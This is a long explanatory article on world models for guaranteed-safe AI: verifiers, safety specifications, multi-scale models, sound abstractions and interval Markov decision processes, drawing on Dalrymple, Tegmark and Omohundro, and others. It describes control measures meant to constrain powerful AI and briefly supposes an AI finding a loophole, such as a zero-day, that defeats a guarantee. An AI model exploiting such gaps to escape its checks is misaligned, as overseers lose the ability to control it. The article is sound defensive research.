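# Multi-scale world models for guaranteed-safe AI: how they would work and whether they are feasible

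## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and what does its world model have to do?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for making advanced AI systems safe by proof, whereas current practice relies mostly on testing. A checking procedure would derive a quantitative guarantee about each system's behaviour from a mathematical model of its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and grouped several existing research agendas under it. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

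The case for guaranteed-safe AI starts from the limits of testing. Developers can run a system on many inputs, or pay skilled people to provoke it into bad behaviour, and these tests may uncover faults but can't show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. They compare AI development to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They argue that above some threshold of risk, AI developers should carry the same burden of proof as the makers of aircraft or nuclear plants.

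### The three components

A guaranteed-safe system needs a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs change the world; a safety specification, which states formally which outcomes are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

A safety layer for a robot arm that works beside a person has a small version of all three. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes this layer, called SARA shield. The work comes from robotics, not the guaranteed-safe AI literature, but its parts correspond closely to those of guaranteed-safe AI.

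The world model consists of a state and its dynamics. The state is the list of quantities that describe the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the arm's joints and the location of each part of the person's body. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes, given what the arm does. The laws of mechanics provide this rule for the arm, with an allowance for disturbances. Nobody has an equivalent rule for the person, so for the person SARA shield's model contains only the assumption that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second, a figure from an industrial standard. This part of the model is nondeterministic, meaning that it lists what might happen without giving probabilities. The proof must therefore cover every case, whether the person reaches forward, steps back or stumbles. From the last measured position, the shield calculates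 the whole region that the body could occupy over the next moments, and that region grows with time.

The specification for an earlier version of the shield required that the region the person could reach not meet the region the arm could reach while the arm was moving. The 2024 version permits contact if the arm is slow enough that the kinetic energy of the part touching the person stays below a threshold for pain or injury. This threshold depends on the body part and is lower where the arm could trap the person against a table or wall.

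In every control cycle, the shield takes the next short piece of the intended movement, adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to rest, and checks the combined sequence against the specification. The arm carries out the intended piece if the sequence passes; otherwise it carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last sequence that passed. Because the arm starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop, if it is safe at one step, it is safe at the next, as long as the assumptions hold. The program that proposes the movements can be a neural network that no one understands, because the shield checks only the movements themselves.

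Dalrymple and colleagues give a general version of this structure in an appendix. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. A policy π is the AI's way of choosing actions from what it has observed and done so far. A world model is then a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

The inner part, Δ(O × S), stands for probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The outer P means that the model returns a set of such distributions. If the set has one member, the model gives definite probabilities for what follows an action (Bayesian uncertainty). A larger set expresses nondeterminism, where it is unknown which distribution applies (Knightian uncertainty). The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result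 falls in a permitted range.

In practice the number is often an upper bound on the probability of harm. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, gives the example of requiring a probability below 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand, that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Unlike with an estimate, if the model is right, the true probability may be far lower than the bound but never higher. Where the model is nondeterministic, the bound has to hold for the worst case in the set.

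The verifier's evidence can be a certificate, which, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, is much easier to check than to find. A powerful, untrusted AI could therefore do the searching, while a checker of a few hundred lines of human-written code confirms the result. But Ammann observes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that once proof search scales up, trust rests mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to audit.

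### Why the proof is only as good as the model

An engineer can prove some useful properties without a world model, such as that a tiny change to an image never changes the label a classifier gives it, because they concern only the system's inputs and outputs. Proving physical safety also requires a model of what those outputs do in the world. The same motor command to a robot arm is harmless when the space around the arm is empty and dangerous when a hand is in the way, so checking the commands alone cannot show that the arm will not hurt anyone. A critic quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that the guarantee for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars covered only the correct running of the lander's onboard software, and not the physical process of landing or even a defective transistor in the computer.

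Adding a world model extends the proof to outcomes, but the proof then depends on new assumptions. Thumm and colleagues assume that the system measures the person's position with bounded error and delay, that the arm follows its planned path within a known tolerance, and that the model encloses every fixed object that could trap someone. The person must stay under the speed limit and must not actively move into a painful contact. The shield takes the 95th percentile of human dimensions as its upper limit, so someone must tell the system when an unusually large person works nearby. A worker who lunges at three metres per second breaks the speed assumption and may get hurt, even though the theorem is still true.

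Critics regard this as the framework's weak point. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three components move the problem around without solving it, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He thinks that time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of research priorities, describes a related distinction in systems engineering between verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof answers only the first question, so even a correct proof won't reveal that the world model it relies on is wrong.

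Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Making beliefs explicit is more useful when people know how to test them, as they do with how fast a hand moves. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This inference is weaker than it looks, because an AI might predict the world well by means that no human can audit, and good predictions do not by themselves supply a bound on the probability of harm.

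The more persuasive part of the defence is that a model can be reliable without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that only places a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees. That is enough to prove that the system won't reach 60 degrees and overheat, as long as the true temperature lies inside the range the model allows. Engineers can also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup controller when observations leave that range.

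But too much caution of this kind makes a guarantee useless. If the robot's model allowed the person to move at any speed, the person's reachable region would fill the room at once, and the only provably safe arm under the no-contact rule would be one that never moved. A guarantee that is true but too loose to permit any useful action is called a vacuous bound. A world model therefore has to include what will actually happen while ruling out enough other possibilities for the AI to act usefully.

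### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it were successfully built. The last column below adds what a user of each model would have to trust.

| Level | World model | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | That deployment resembles training |
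| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator's predictions in situations nobody has tested |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to specific human-made models | The learning process and the choice of tests |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited | The experts' judgement |
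| 4 | Models of real phenomena, with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The laws, and data about starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the surroundings |

A black-box simulator that predicts well on average may still be a poor basis for a guarantee. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since errors in the observations, the state or the dynamics can propagate into unsafe decisions. The causal models of Levels 2 and 3 can be inspected, unlike a black-box simulator. They set out which quantities influence which others, so a specialist can dispute a particular link. They can also represent what happens when an AI intervenes in a process instead of just observing it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect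 language models to write many of these models as probabilistic programs.

Level 4 adds a formal link to physics by requiring the world model to be a sound abstraction of physical laws. A sound abstraction is a coarser model that allows for everything the detailed one can do, so a safety proof on the coarse model also holds for the detailed one. The paper places models that engineers build by hand, such as those behind aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because engineers seldom derive such models formally from fundamental laws. Even perfect knowledge of those laws would not be enough. As the paper acknowledges, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physical laws don't contain. Modellers have to infer those facts from data.

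Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model. At Level 0 the developer has left the assumptions about the world unstated, and at Level 5 the proof makes none, so what it proves must hold in every possible world. Few statements about safety can meet that standard. "The controller never issues a command above a set speed" might, given working hardware, but "the arm never injures anyone" cannot, because in some possible world a person jumps at the arm. A single system may mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Level 5 for its sensors and a weaker level for its interactions with society, in which case any conclusion that depends on both parts is only as secure as the weaker one.

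### From one scale to several

Under the definition of guaranteed-safe AI, the world model should cover "all potential future effects" of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification. Where feasible, it should overapproximate them, which means allowing for more than can really happen. This is demanding, but limiting it to relevant effects keeps it within reason. If the specification concerns injuries from a robot arm, the model needs to include bodies, joints and nearby walls, but not the factory's accounts.

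The world model has to cover more as the AI can affect more and as the specification becomes broader. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, an AI that screens requests for synthetic DNA, whose world model would have to connect molecular structure to disease. They also propose an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate, which would need a climate model that also tracked the health of ecosystems. Dalrymple wants models of all the causal pathways by which an AI might cause harm in its task, and gives examples that cross fields: a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, and a vaccine programme changes the course of an epidemic.

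Suppose an AI manages the response to an epidemic. The vaccine it chooses acts on molecules inside cells, which affects patients and hospitals, then a government's decision about a lockdown, and then the power grid. No single set of variables can describe all of this. A molecular description of a city would be far too large to compute with, and a model of electricity demand has no variable for toxicity. The modeller needs several scales, each a level of description with its own variables and laws, and links that let a result at one scale serve as an assumption at another. A multi-scale world model is a set of models linked in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues point to science as the precedent, since physicists treat fluids as made of molecules, molecules as made of atoms, and so on.

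People are the hardest part to include in a world model. According to the paper, probably no one can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, so it recommends nondeterminism, as with the robot arm. The method works for the arm because a single speed limit rules out nearly everything that matters over the next second. No comparable limit applies to a population reacting to a policy over several months, so a set of behaviours wide enough to include what people will really do may be too wide for anyone to prove anything useful.

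Even if the model at each scale is good, errors could build up between scales. The paper shows with a simple calculation how error builds up over time. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. Links between scales can introduce more error, because a slightly wrong result about molecules becomes an input to the model of patients, whose output feeds the model of the epidemic.

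Even if every one of those models were exact, real-world safety might not split into smaller claims about the parts, which is how proofs about large systems usually work. For example, a lockdown could satisfy every requirement in the epidemic model but disrupt the pattern of electricity demand that the power grid's proof assumes.

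## What would a model running from physics to society look like?

Nobody has built a world model that runs from physics to society, but several researchers have described how one might work. They agree that it would be a collection of smaller models rather than a single simulation. They differ on who would write the smaller models, in what language, and how strictly they would have to fit together.

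### The Open Agency Architecture

The most detailed design is *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which Dalrymple posted as davidad in late 2022 and has since marked as largely outdated by his work at ARIA. It outlines an AI system that would help humanity through the years in which someone might build a catastrophically dangerous AI. The plan separates three jobs: learning how the world works and what people want, planning with that knowledge, and acting in real time. MuZero, a game-playing program, similarly learns a model of a game and searches that model for good moves. Unlike MuZero's model, which people cannot read, Dalrymple's would have to be as understandable to a group of people as existing science is.

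Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, explained in April 2023 how people and AI would write the world model together. An agenda-setting system recommends which phenomenon to add next. Language models of nearly human ability, called modellers, then search the scientific literature (some two million papers, only a handful of them crucial) and write a formal description of the phenomenon. Human experts check the description line by line. Version-control software records every edit, who approved it, and any disagreements the reviewers have agreed to leave unresolved. Each edit should be small enough for one expert in the relevant field to understand completely. Some modellers also look for mistakes by searching for sequences of events that the world model allows but people would find very surprising.

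To show that people can review something so large, davidad points to Google's codebase, which has several billion lines, each reviewed by at least three people. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because programmers can run their code and see it fail, while a wrong statement about the immune system may go unnoticed until an AI acts on it. Meanwhile, AI has made the writing much easier. Ammann cites a 2026 test in which the AI Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Expert review is therefore likely to be slower than the writing.

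Kolly and Segerie compare the finished model to a mixture of Google Earth, the video game Grand Theft Auto 4 and the spaceflight simulator Kerbal Space Program. Unlike a game, it would contain several theories of the same thing, at different levels of detail and with overlapping domains of validity (the ranges of conditions in which they hold). For example, the equations of fluid flow and a simulation of individual molecules both describe air in an ordinary pipe, but only the molecular simulation works in an extremely narrow channel. Where the domains overlap, modellers can check one theory against the other and pass results between them.

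A summary in the comments on Dalrymple's post illustrates why a proof might need many scales. Suppose someone asks an AI to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, without any other large effect on the world. A dangerous by-product might be a molecule, so the model would run from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. Because nobody can be sure of every detail, it would be a large set of models, and the AI's plan would have to succeed with high probability in all of them. The hope is that any harmful plan would visibly cause harm in at least one model, while some useful plans would still pass in every model. The commenter thought that the proposal depended heavily on this balance and that a toy example should be able to demonstrate it. Dalrymple reportedly agreed.

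### A different resolution for each task

Even a single room is too big to simulate molecule by molecule, since it holds around 10²⁷ molecules of air. Kolly and Segerie propose using the finest scales only where they matter. If a robot in the room is doing a chemistry experiment, the world model must include the laws of chemistry to rule out an explosion. Otherwise, the model can generally leave out the microscopic level and describe the room as furniture, people and a moving robot.

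They do not say what would trigger the use of the chemical model, and the choice affects safety. A robot that is only cleaning the room might knock bleach into an acidic cleaning product and release chlorine gas. A model that included chemistry only during planned experiments would not predict this. A safer rule would be to use the coarse model alone only when the verifier can show that certain conditions will hold, such as every container staying closed and below a certain temperature, and to add the chemical model otherwise.

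The architecture divides the AI's work in a similar way. A top-level policy plans coarsely, because planning in full detail would take too much computation. It hands small jobs, such as writing a program, moving an object with a robot arm or talking to a patient, to narrow agents. Each narrow agent trains in a simulator that runs only a small part of the world model, but at a higher resolution. For the chemistry robot, the top-level policy might decide which compound to make and how hot the flask may get, while a narrow agent practises pouring in a detailed simulation of the bench.

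The agents also work under time limits, perhaps a week for the top-level policy and a minute for a narrow agent. An agent's reward turns negative if it has not shut down gracefully before its time runs out. Other limits could confine an agent to one region of space or one level of abstraction. The top-level policy does not need cameras, since it only has to find out whether each job succeeded. Separate software combines the sensor readings and estimates the state of the world for the narrow agents.

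This arrangement saves a great deal of computation, but safety then depends partly on how each small simulation handles what crosses its boundary. Heat and fumes leave the bench, and a colleague may walk up to it. If the detailed simulation treats the bench as sealed, and the coarse model treats the fumes as already handled by the narrow agent, both models may predict a safe outcome even though the room could fill with gas.

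### Building up from provable parts

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro start from individual devices instead of a model of the whole world. They propose building civilisation's dangerous equipment out of "provably compliant systems", which may be hardware, software, social systems or a combination. Each system comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification.

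The bottom layer is hardware that checks a proof before it acts. A computer chip, for example, would refuse to run any program that did not carry a proof of its own compliance. No program could break this restriction, so for software it would be like a law of physics. Similar checks, called provable contracts, would control drones, robots and DNA synthesis machines. Above these, meta-contracts would govern how people write and change the contracts, for instance by setting a voting procedure or requiring compliance with local law. The highest meta-contract might express basic human values.

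They illustrate the idea with a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The AI that designs molecules would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans, and without a proof of safety the synthesis machine would not make the DNA and the drones would not fly. Several independent barriers are better than one, but they do not remove the need for a multi-scale model, because proving that a molecule is safe for humans requires a model that connects molecules to disease. Formal proof is much closer to feasible for a simpler requirement, such as that a machine never unlocks without the right key.

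Dividing a system into parts can also make proofs easier to find, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. In Tegmark and Omohundro's simplified calculation, there are 2²ⁿ candidate proofs of length 2n, but if the proof splits into two halves of length n, a search has to cover only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates. For n = 20, this cuts the search from about a trillion candidates to about two million. The saving depends on finding an intermediate claim that both halves can use, and a safety property that involves the whole system at once may not have one.

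Tegmark and Omohundro connect the devices to physics by noting that a classical or quantum computation can approximate any physical system. Researchers would have to bound the approximation error and work out how it affects the system's behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest formalising the hierarchy of approximations that physicists already use, but they leave this as a challenge for others. The physical level matters because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

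The 2024 framework paper, which Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote, suggests using approximate models as modules of one another to save computation. A fluid model, for example, needs a few numbers such as density and viscosity. A model of molecules can supply them, using forces between molecules calculated by a model of atoms. Predicting how water flows through a pipe then doesn't require tracking every atom. The specification must also require that the system stay within the conditions where the theories are accurate.

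Physics suits this method because a fluid's behaviour depends on its molecules mainly through a few averages. It is much less clear which few numbers a model of hospital patients should pass to a model of a government. Tegmark and Omohundro include society in their plan and propose designing incentives so that people and companies act in each other's interest. But their contracts are secure because a chip checks a device's actions and makes it physically unable to break them, and voters and ministers can't be bound that way.

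They argue that provable safety is nevertheless the only way to control very advanced AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This inference holds if the axioms describe the system completely, as they might for a computer with a finite number of states. If the axioms leave something open, such as how a person will move, the lack of a proof means only that the property fails in some world consistent with the axioms, which may not be ours.

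### One language for many kinds of model

Modules written by different specialists can exchange results only if they share a language, so Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA makes a common modelling language one of the programme's main goals. The language would not be an ontology, which is a list of the kinds of things in the world and how they can be related, because a list containing people, hospitals and viruses would soon prove incomplete. Dalrymple follows *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which argues that the outside world is endlessly complex, so designers should build in only general methods for capturing that complexity.

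Dalrymple wants a meta-ontology instead, a framework in which people can write many different ontologies. Ordinary differential equations are one example. They describe how quantities change without specifying what the quantities are, so the same mathematics works for planets, chemical reactions or fox populations. But they are awkward for describing other things, such as a hospital running out of beds. The new language would combine five families of existing formalisms. The last column below gives possible uses for each in the example of an AI that manages an epidemic.

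| Family | How it describes change | Possible use in an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | Quantities change continuously, with or without random noise | A drug spreading through the body |
| Markov processes | A system moves between states, with probabilities that depend only on its present state | A patient becoming infected and recovering |
| Hybrid systems | Continuous change mixes with sudden switches | A power grid whose circuit breakers can trip |
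| Petri nets | Events use up and produce resources, and several can happen at once | Beds, nurses and vaccine doses in a hospital |
| Probabilistic models | Variables influence one another with stated probabilities | The effect of a lockdown on electricity demand |

Dalrymple counts large language models among the probabilistic models, so the modelling language could also describe an AI system that is part of the situation.

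Every model in the language would have a state space and a dynamics, as the robot arm's model does, but with very few restrictions on either. The state space could be discrete or continuous, and could even have infinitely many dimensions. It would only have to be σ-compact, meaning that a sequence of compact pieces can cover it. (The number line qualifies, because the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on together cover it.) The dynamics could be any rule for working out some facts about a system's course from others. It need not run forwards in time, so a rule for inferring from electricity use whether a lockdown was in force would count.

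The language must also represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, because the modeller will have good probabilities for some things and none for others. Suppose a power cut has a probability of 1% if the government orders a lockdown and 0.2% if it does not, and nobody can say how likely a lockdown is. Someone who insisted on a single probability might guess 50% for the lockdown, which gives 0.6% for the power cut. Dalrymple would keep both possibilities and every mixture of them, so the probability of a power cut could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1%, and a safety proof would have to use 1%.

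Mathematicians call such a collection of probability distributions a credal set. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed with AI safety in mind, builds on the same idea. To connect models, the language also needs a rule for what happens when one uncertain step follows another. A mathematical structure called a monad supplies this rule, and Dalrymple wants a single monad for both kinds of uncertainty.

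Combining them is difficult because the order of the steps can matter. For example, suppose one step is a fair coin toss and the other is somebody's unknown choice of heads or tails. If the choice comes first, it matches the coin with probability one half. If the toss comes first, the person may have seen the result, so the probability of a match could be anything from zero to one. Two models of separate parts of the world should ideally give the same answer when combined in either order. Participants at a 2023 workshop for the programme listed this as an open problem, along with whether safety proofs for the parts of a system can yield one for the whole.

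The more general the language, the harder it may be for experts to check what others write in it. Kolly and Segerie report Kosoy's view that only three people fully understood the sequence of texts on infra-Bayesianism. An epidemiologist who reviews a model of infection cannot be expected to master that theory. Software could hide most of the mathematics, and Kolly and Segerie mention AlgebraicJulia as an early attempt. Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 still includes the meta-ontology and compares it to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the foundation of most modern databases.

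### A decentralised alternative

The Gaia Network is a proposal to reach similar goals without a central project. Participants would publish models much as people publish pages on the World Wide Web. A farmer's model might describe one field, and could exchange information with models of neighbouring fields and of farms in general. Models of the same thing would compete, with users choosing the one that predicted best for them. Participants would have an economic reason to share what they know.

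The Open Agency Architecture has one part of the system build the world model and a distant part act on it, whereas in the Gaia Network the same local agent would observe its surroundings, update its model, and recommend or take actions. The Gaia Network's designers expect this to make errors easier to notice, because agents would continually test their models against reality. They would also accept approximate probabilities at first and add stricter methods later, because they think formal guarantees based on oversimplified models create false certainty.

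The proposal had a working prototype by 2023. In a pilot with farming and conservation projects in Colombia, each piece of land had its own agent, which used satellite data and the projects' reports to predict the health of the ecosystem. The developers used ChatGPT to help turn expert knowledge into probabilistic programs. They had not yet built the system for deciding which participants to trust, or the one for paying them.

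The network is easier to start than Dalrymple's project, but without a requirement to cover the worst case, it would provide estimates rather than the upper bounds that guaranteed-safe AI needs. Competition between models can improve forecasts of soil health, because new measurements keep arriving, but it is a poor way to learn about rare catastrophes, because a model that ignores them may predict best for years.

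### Is enough of science ready?

Dalrymple's original plan depends on what he calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that it is feasible to train a world model that a group of people fully understands and that describes the critical processes accurately enough to end the period of acute danger from AI. Kolly and Segerie add that the model must not take too much computation, because an AI has to train on it.

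Kolly and Segerie argue that the model needs only quantum chemistry and the scales above it. They say it can leave out more advanced physics because the verifier would reject any plan that might interfere with the experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry replied that simulations are nowhere near complete enough. Another commenter, guessing at what Dalrymple would say, suggested that economics and politics could be modelled coarsely if the specification mainly concerned the boundaries between people, but was a little sceptical of the idea. Kolly and Segerie say it is unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to include.

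According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple agreed that building such a model would be among humanity's most significant scientific projects but believed it would cost less than CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that cost several billion dollars to build. They give no budget for it. They point out that Microsoft Flight Simulator already exists, and they expect that AI will one day write such programs quickly. But a flight simulator only has to convince its players, whereas the world model has to include whatever an AI might do that its makers did not foresee.

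One commenter tested the cost claim with a very modest guarantee, that a user can always see which programs are running on a computer. An AI might defeat it with a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. If the world model had to rule out every such flaw, the project might first have to verify all the computer's hardware and software. Another commenter replied that the model need not know the flaws, as long as it rejects any action that might exploit one. This answer is reasonable, but it brings back the problem of vacuous bounds. The second commenter conceded that something can be safe but useless, like a sponge, and that how much useful work would remain possible was "wide open".

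A more demanding test is a factory that makes robots. Such a factory would involve most of the scales, from battery chemistry and machinery to workers and suppliers. One sceptic found it implausible that anyone could use this method to build and run a provably safe robot factory, and thought that AI systems would need to manage at least something comparable to be useful. The sceptic also recommended building small prototypes before investing heavily in the mathematics, to show whether the central ideas worked.

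Kolly and Segerie's roadmap began with prototypes. In 2023, researchers were to build a toy version of the video game Super Mario with a model that used infra-Bayesian uncertainty, and then apply the same methods to electricity grids. An international consortium would start on the full system by 2029. One reader thought the simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6.

About two years after publication, one of the two authors reviewed the plan's progress. Dalrymple had done better than expected at building a coalition and had secured $74 million over four years. But no one had produced the Super Mario example, and the author said the lack of prototypes was the main reason they didn't recommend such approaches more to policymakers. The author still considered the plan uniquely promising but thought it would probably not be ready in time. A researcher who had studied infra-Bayesianism for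 half a year replied that they could not tell what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario was supposed to be.

In his original post, davidad argued that if one of the plan's hypotheses was false, people would discover this before deployment, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. Discovery before deployment is likely if the model is too slow or if no useful plan passes the verifier. It is less likely if the model omits something nobody thought of, because the proof would still succeed.

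## How can a proof about a coarse model hold for the detailed world?

A verifier will almost always have to work with a coarser model than the one scientists trust most. The temperature of a chemical reactor, for example, can take infinitely many values, and no program can check them one at a time. Engineers therefore group the temperatures into a few ranges and prove something about the ranges. The proof also holds for the reactor if the coarse model is a sound abstraction, one that allows for everything the detailed model can do.

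### What makes an abstraction sound

The definition involves two models and a relation between them. The detailed model has a set of states, X, and a dynamics, f, which gives the probabilities of the next state. The coarse model has its own set of states, A, and its own dynamics, g. The relation, *a*, lists the coarse states that can stand for each detailed state. For a reactor, the relation might link every temperature from 80 to 120 degrees to a coarse state called Warm.

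We can test the coarse model by comparing two ways to predict the next coarse state from a detailed state. One is to run the detailed model for a step and then look up the coarse state of the result. The other is to look up the coarse state first and then run the coarse model for a step. The abstraction is sound if, for every detailed state, the coarse model's prediction includes every coarse state the first method can produce, even if it also includes others.

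Dalrymple and colleagues give the definition in symbols. With Δ for probability distributions and P for sets, as in their definition of a world model, the parts are

f : X → ΔX,  a : X → PA,  g : A → ΔA,

and the abstraction is sound if

f ; a ⪯ a ; g.

The semicolon means "then", and ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows everything the left-hand side does.

This condition is very strict if each detailed state has only one coarse state. A single distribution for Warm could be right for every temperature in the range only if they all had exactly the same chance of moving to Hot. Some systems have exact coarse laws like this. For the rest, researchers let g return a set of distributions wide enough to include the true one for every temperature in the range. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) defines an abstraction as sound if, for every region, every point in it and every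 action, the true distribution over next regions belongs to the set that the abstraction assigns to that region and action.

The proof then treats each step as if an opponent picked the worst distribution in the set. If the probability of an explosion stays below 1% even then, it also stays below 1% in the detailed model, because the opponent could have picked any distribution that occurs there.

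Sound abstractions also stack, which is what a multi-scale model needs. Suppose that one relation, a, soundly links a model of molecules to a model of reactor temperatures, and that another, b, soundly links the temperatures to a model of the whole plant, with dynamics h. Then

f ; a ; b ⪯ a ; g ; b ⪯ a ; b ; h,

so a safety proof about the plant holds for the molecules as well. (One step of the plant model may correspond to a huge number of molecular steps, in which case f stands for the whole run of small steps.) The argument works for any number of scales. But every link may add possibilities that cannot really occur, and the proof at the top has to cover them all.

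The specification must also carry over to the coarse model. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) counts a region as safe only if every state inside it is safe. If the danger begins at 120 degrees and a region runs from 110 to 130, the whole region counts as unsafe. The resulting controller measures the real state, finds the region that contains it and takes the action used for that region in the proof. A faulty thermometer can therefore invalidate the guarantee unless the model allows for measurement error.

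### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

The usual coarse model for this purpose is an interval Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states and actions, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the chosen action. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that a noisy system still needs probabilities after its states are divided into regions, because random disturbances can carry it from the same state, under the same action, into different regions. These probabilities also vary within a region, so the interval version gives each transition a lower and an upper probability.

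*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) describes the standard way to find the lower and upper probabilities. Let T(t | x, u) be the probability that the system moves from point x into region t under action u. The lower probability of moving from region s to region t under u is the smallest value of T(t | x, u) for any point x in s, and the upper probability is the largest. The opponent may choose any probabilities p(t) that stay within these limits and add up to 1.

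The verifier then works backwards from the bad outcome. Let hₖ(s) be the bound on the probability of harm within k steps from region s. For an unsafe region, it is always 1. For the others, h₀ is 0, and each further step uses

hₖ₊₁(s) = minᵤ maxₚ Σₜ p(t) hₖ(t).

The controller picks the action u that makes harm least likely, and the opponent picks the probabilities p that make it most likely.

Suppose a reactor can be Cool, Warm or Hot, where Hot is unsafe and there are no actions to choose. In one step, it goes from Cool to Warm with a probability of at most 0.1, from Warm to Hot with a probability of at most 0.05, and never directly from Cool to Hot. The bound on the probability of reaching Hot within one step is therefore 0 from Cool and 0.05 from Warm. Within two steps from Cool, the bound is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, because the reactor can only reach Hot through Warm.

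If we now merge Cool and Warm into a single state, OK, the probability of going from OK to Hot lies between 0 (if the reactor is Cool) and 0.05 (if it is Warm). The opponent picks 0.05 both times, so the two-step bound becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. This bound is still valid but about twenty times looser, because the merged model omits the step a Cool reactor needs to warm up. If the specification required a probability below 0.01, the verifier would approve the reactor with the three-state model but reject it with the two-state model.

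Giving the merged state the average of 0 and 0.05 instead would make the abstraction unsound, because it would put the risk for a Warm reactor at 0.025 when the true risk could be 0.05.

### Why bounds come out loose

Intervals create some looseness of their own because they bound the probability of each destination separately. Gracia and Lahijanian give an example in which a random disturbance falls into one of five equally likely bands. One band always carries the system into region 5 or region 6, but which of the two may depend on the exact starting point. The system therefore lands in one of these regions with probability at least 1/5. But the lower bound for each region alone is 0, so the opponent may set both probabilities to 0, which is impossible in the real system. Gracia and Lahijanian instead assign the probability of 1/5 to the pair and let the opponent decide only how to split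 it between the two regions.

This can greatly affect the guarantee. In one of their tests, a simulated vehicle with three variables had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden area. With 27,001 regions and 37 bands of disturbance, the interval method guaranteed an average success probability of only 0.048, although the vehicle succeeded in 87% of simulated runs. That bound is vacuous because it is too low to justify letting the vehicle drive. Their own method raised the guarantee to 0.41 with the same regions and bands, and to 0.71 with 101 bands. Success in simulation rose only to 91%, so most of the improvement in the guarantee came from a tighter proof rather than better driving.

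A lack of data also loosens bounds. Nazeri and colleagues treat the system's dynamics as unknown, except for a limit on how much the next state can change when the present state or the action changes slightly. Each of their observations consists of a state, an action and the next state. Around each observed next state they draw a box large enough to include where every other point in the starting region would have gone under the same random disturbance. The share of boxes that lie completely inside a target region gives the lower bound on the probability of moving there, and the share that touch it gives the upper bound. A statistical correction then widens the interval to allow for the limited number of observations.

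The result is a guarantee with two numbers, for instance 95% confidence that the probability of success is at least 87%. The remaining 5% is the chance that the data were misleading and the guarantee is wrong. That is large compared with a permitted risk of one in ten thousand, but reducing it takes relatively little extra data. By the researchers' formula, raising the confidence to 99.9999% in their largest example would take about 45% more observations, whereas halving the statistical error in the intervals would take four times the original number.

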